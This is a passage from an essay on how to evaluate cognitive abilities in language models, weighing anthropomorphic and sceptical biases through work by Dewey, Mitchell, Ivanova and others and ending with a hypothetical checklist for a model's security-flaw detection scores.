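On the strong reading of Morgan's Canon, an evaluator assumes the lower explanation until someone rules it out. The best argument for this policy is that people see minds too readily. Freire and colleagues describe one theory that this tendency evolved because mistaking a bush for a predator was much less dangerous for our ancestors than mistaking a predator for a bush. They add that people may respond to a program as if it had a mind even when they know it is a program. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that anthropomorphic terms are common, and increasingly so, in work on language models.

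But a sceptical default can overcorrect. Dewey, in *Anthropomorphism & Anthropectomy as Friendly Competitors*, argues that trained psychologists may already lean towards denying animals human qualities. A rule for choosing between explanations has so much influence that it may replace one bias with the other. People also underrate machines in some settings. Hussain and colleagues cite research on "algorithm aversion", the tendency to rely on a human adviser rather than an algorithm that does as well or better.

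The assumptions Ibrahim and Cheng call anthropomorphic include the ideas that models must reason in natural language and that they should take tests made for humans. Either assumption can make a model look worse than it is, and a sceptical default would make that error harder to notice.

### Even-handed empiricism

The philosopher Elliott Sober wrote of research on animals that "the only prophylactic we need is empiricism", and Millière and Rathkopf apply his remark to language models. An evaluator who follows this advice favours neither explanation in advance and looks for evidence that would distinguish between them.

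Buckner gives this attitude some structure by combining Hume's Dictum with the weak reading of the Canon. Millière and Rathkopf's work supplies correctives for the later stages, namely checking failures for auxiliary factors and judging unfamiliar methods by their generality. Using these correctives is better than compensating for an unfair test by reading the score generously, because nobody knows how generous to be.

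Dewey doubts that any such rule is neutral. Even if researchers apply the Canon equally to people and animals, it favours less sophisticated explanations, and so does any rule for choosing between explanations that fit the data equally well. This is a good objection to the strong reading, but the weak reading leaves open which explanation is right. Dewey's objection to Sober is more practical. Scientists need hunches to decide what to test and to keep going when results are discouraging, and an agnostic may lack that motivation.

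### Competition between opposite biases

Dewey therefore recommends leaving both biases in place. "Anthropectic" principles favour explanations that make animals differ from people, while anthropomorphic ones favour similarity. An individual researcher has no good reason to prefer either, but Dewey argues that the field benefits from having both. Researchers then investigate more hypotheses between them, can work on the side that suits their hunches, and have an incentive to find the other side's mistakes. Dewey compares this to a trial, in which the prosecution and defence each argue one side.

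In a dispute about whether infants prefer those who help others, a rival group found a possible flaw in the original study, but the strongest evidence came from a large joint replication. In 2007, researchers showed infants a puppet struggling up a hill. One character helped it and another pushed it down, and the infants almost always reached for the helper. In 2012, a second group pointed out that the climber had bounced at the top only when it was helped. When they varied the bouncing, the infants preferred the character paired with the bounce. One of the 2007 researchers replied in 2015 that the second group's films had obscured what the climber was trying to do. In 2024, a third group repeated the original experiment in 37 laboratories and found no significant preference for the helper.

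The stronger side might win. Dewey answers this worry with a computer simulation by Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon, in which some agents explored new areas and others followed earlier agents. Mixed groups did best, and most proportions worked about equally well. But the agents differed in how they searched rather than in what they hoped to find, so the simulation is only suggestive, as Dewey accepts. In AI, the two sides also have unequal access to evidence, because outsiders cannot inspect the training data of many leading models.

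An evaluator who must report next week on whether a model is safe has to weigh the evidence that exists now. Even-handedness suits that task better than competition between opposing sides, though competition may improve the evidence a field has in ten years. The evaluator can still borrow from Dewey by asking one colleague to argue that the model has the ability and another to argue that it lacks it.

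### Mitchell's six principles

Melanie Mitchell proposed six principles for testing AI in a keynote at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in December 2025 and published them in *AI Magazine* in 2026. The examples in the table come from her summary of the talk, *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*.

| Principle | One of her examples | What the example warns against |
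|---|---|---|
| Be aware of your own anthropomorphic biases | A monkey's "smile" that signals terror | Overrating |
| Be sceptical of hypotheses and design control experiments | Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic | Overrating |
| Test new variations of the items | Letter puzzles in altered alphabets | Overrating |
| Be curious about mechanisms | The rules that models gave for ConceptARC puzzles | Overrating |
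| Consider performance versus competence | Infants who do not search for a hidden toy | Underrating |
| Analyse types of failure and embrace negative results | GPT-4's errors when the right answer is unlikely text | Ignoring what errors reveal |

Only the fifth principle is mainly meant to prevent underrating. The psychologist Jean Piaget saw that infants younger than about nine months do not search for a hidden object, and concluded that they do not know it still exists. Later researchers suggested that the infants do know this but forget to search or cannot coordinate the necessary movements.

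Four of the others would also guard against underrating if evaluators applied them to failures. The claim that a model lacks an ability needs controls, as did the claim that the horse Clever Hans could count. Hans seemed to count by tapping his hoof, but the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that he failed when the questioner did not know the answer or was out of sight. A new variation of a test item can reveal a success as well as a failure. Knowing the mechanism behind a failure, or the type of error, can show whether a lack of the tested ability caused it. The first principle is the exception because it names only anthropomorphic bias, but evaluators could fix this by watching for anthropocentric bias too.

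Mitchell has reason for her emphasis, since companies make sweeping claims from narrow tests and, she complains, people dismiss negative results because AI is improving so fast. Given Bowman's figures, researchers could address both concerns by publishing failures and stating which model failed and when, so that nobody mistakes a failure for a fact about later models.

### What research on animals adds

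Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose five principles from animal research, most of which overlap with Mitchell's. One that goes further is to "meet the organism where it is". Under this principle, experimenters should challenge a theory but never put the subject at a disadvantage, for example by judging it on a task it isn't built to do.

Rane and colleagues also borrow the label "functional" from research on animal teaching. Adult meerkats bring injured prey to young pups, and do so less as the pups grow. Researchers call this "functional" teaching, which describes the behaviour without claiming that the adults know what the pups have learned. An evaluator could similarly say that a model has a functional theory of mind. The label is helpful as long as the evaluator says what evidence would justify dropping the word "functional", since otherwise it becomes another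 way of saying "not genuine".

Rane and colleagues' own experiment shows that good principles do not guarantee a safe conclusion. *Position* reports tests of transitive inference, such as concluding from A > B and B > C that A > C, on OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o. The model was right 97% of the time when given a list of animals in order of size, and 78% of the time when the list reversed their real sizes. In a final version, it saw pairs drawn from seven unrelated words with a hidden order, and learned from feedback which word in each pair was correct. It practised only on neighbouring pairs. On new pairs it scored 40%, roughly chance, and Rane and colleagues concluded that it lacked a generalizable ability.

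But feedback on neighbouring pairs does not logically determine how other pairs compare. Rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper, yet rock loses to paper. A model that does not assume a ranking makes no logical error, although several animal species do choose as if there were one. Telling the model that the words are ranked, without giving the ranking, would help show whether it failed at the inference or lacked the assumption.

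In *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz warn against both overrating and underrating machine cognition. Dogs seemed unable to keep track of a hidden reward when an experimenter moved it in a container, but later work showed that they were following the container. Language models have a similar problem with long sums, because of how software divides numbers into tokens. If the software groups digits in threes from the left, the model receives 1234567 as 123-456-7 and 765433 as 765-433, so the final groups, 7 and 433, do not line up. Grouping from the right gives 1-234-567 and 765-433, whose final groups line up. Voudouris and colleagues report that this change can greatly improve models' arithmetic.

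*Toward best research practices in AI Psychology* (Ivanova, 2023) lists 14 recommendations. Researchers should give people the exact test items instead of assuming that people would do well, and should say which population those people represent. Ivanova also describes a control for the Winograd Schema Challenge, in which a model reads "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too small" and must say what is too small. By 2020, models got over 90% of these questions right. Yanai Elazar and colleagues then removed the first half of each sentence, leaving only something like "because it's too small". Nobody could work out the answer from that, but the models still scored above chance, so word associations must have been helping them.

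Ivanova's default is to test people and models under the same conditions, which can conflict with adapting a test to the model. The same conditions can hinder one more than the other, as when both must answer without writing out their reasoning but only the person can think silently first. She accepts differences in conditions that researchers justify and report. Both recommendations therefore support starting with matching conditions and changing them only to remove an obstacle that is not part of the ability being tested.

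### Letting tasks, concepts and mechanisms revise each other

Even a fair test may target the wrong ability, because the human abilities researchers start from may not suit machines. Millière and Rathkopf therefore describe research as a cycle. Researchers choose a human ability and a task that seems to require it, then investigate how a model does the task. They may find that the task mixes several abilities, or that the model divides the work differently from people. They then revise their list of abilities, design new tasks and repeat the process. The aim is to find the concepts that best predict and explain what models do.

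For example, because Claude 3.5 Haiku uses two paths to add, researchers might replace the concept of "addition" with two narrower abilities, estimating a sum and finding its last digit. A model with only those abilities would make its errors on long sums in the middle digits. The new concepts are useful if Haiku's errors fall there, but researchers should reconsider these concepts if the errors are spread evenly across all the digits.

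One objection is that researchers may keep revising their concepts until any result fits. If a model fails on ten-digit sums, a defender can redefine the ability as adding short numbers, and if it succeeds, a sceptic can add a requirement. The reasoning is also partly circular, as Millière and Rathkopf acknowledge, because where researchers draw a mechanism's boundaries depends on how they conceive of the ability it is supposed to explain.

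Requiring concepts to make predictions gives some protection, since a concept that fits every result predicts nothing. This only works if researchers fix a definition before each test and check any revision on results that did not prompt it. Applying the revised concept to people too would help expose a definition tailored to either humans or machines. Researchers should also say when they have changed a word's meaning, because showing that a model can do addition in a new sense of the word does not answer someone who asked about the old sense.

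### Talking people down

Hussain and colleagues recommend modesty about human cognition, and Buckner's examples of human error encourage it. Taken too far, this modesty becomes the bias that Capraro (2026) defines in *LLMorphism* as the belief that human cognition works like a large language model. People with this bias reason that if models talk like people, perhaps people think like models. This is the ascription fallacy in reverse, because similar output does not show similar processes. The conclusion would not follow even if models reasoned better than people, since the models might reason differently.

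Capraro suggests that the belief could spread by analogy and through vocabulary, as people begin to describe their own memory and imagination with terms like "training data" and "hallucination". Employers might then see workers as replaceable producers of text, and teachers might mistake fluent answers for understanding. People might describe a wrongful act as an output instead of asking about reasons and responsibility. A doctor might give too much weight to what a patient says and overlook visible signs that they are getting worse. People might judge claims by how plausible they sound instead of by the evidence. Capraro presents these harms as hypotheses, because there is no direct evidence yet of how common the belief is or what effects it has.

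Some comparisons between people and machines are still legitimate, since people do predict, imitate and recombine what they have learned. But it is a mistake to treat these similarities as a complete account of human thought. Choice blindness experiments, for instance, are enough to rebut a critic who demands perfect self-knowledge from a machine, but they do not show that people never know their reasons.

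### A checklist applied to one result

In a hypothetical example, a developer tests whether a model can find security flaws by giving it 60 programs, each with one planted flaw. The model finds 12 of the flaws (20%) and three specialists find 54 (90%), so the developer concludes that the model lacks the ability.

1. **Would the relevant people meet the standard?** The developer wants to know whether the model matches an ordinary programmer. Ordinary programmers, tested under the same conditions as the specialists, locate 24 flaws (40%), so the specialists' 90% was the wrong baseline.
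2. **Did the model face an obstacle that the people did not?** The people could run the programs and take their time, while the model had to answer at once. The developer predicts that removing this difference will raise the score, and agrees beforehand that no rise would count against the explanation. The model then locates 39 flaws (65%).
3. **Could the success have another cause?** The planted flaws might resemble published ones. On 60 newly written programs, the model locates 33 (55%), so memorization explains at most a small part of its success.
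4. **How general is the method?** The model mostly feeds a program strange inputs and waits for it to crash. This works on new programs but should miss flaws that cause no crash. A separate test confirms this, as the model finds only 3 of 30 such flaws.
5. **Does the verdict claim more than the tests show?** Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, recommends asking which tasks a system performs reliably and what kind of agency one is tacitly attributing to it. The developer can report that this model, with these tools, often finds flaws that make programs crash. The tests do not show that it understands security in general, or that it would attack anyone.
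6. **What would each mistake cost?** A hospital should not rely on the model as the only check on its software, because it misses nearly half the flaws in the new programs and most of those that cause no crash. But the developer should add safeguards before releasing it, because an attacker may need only one flaw.
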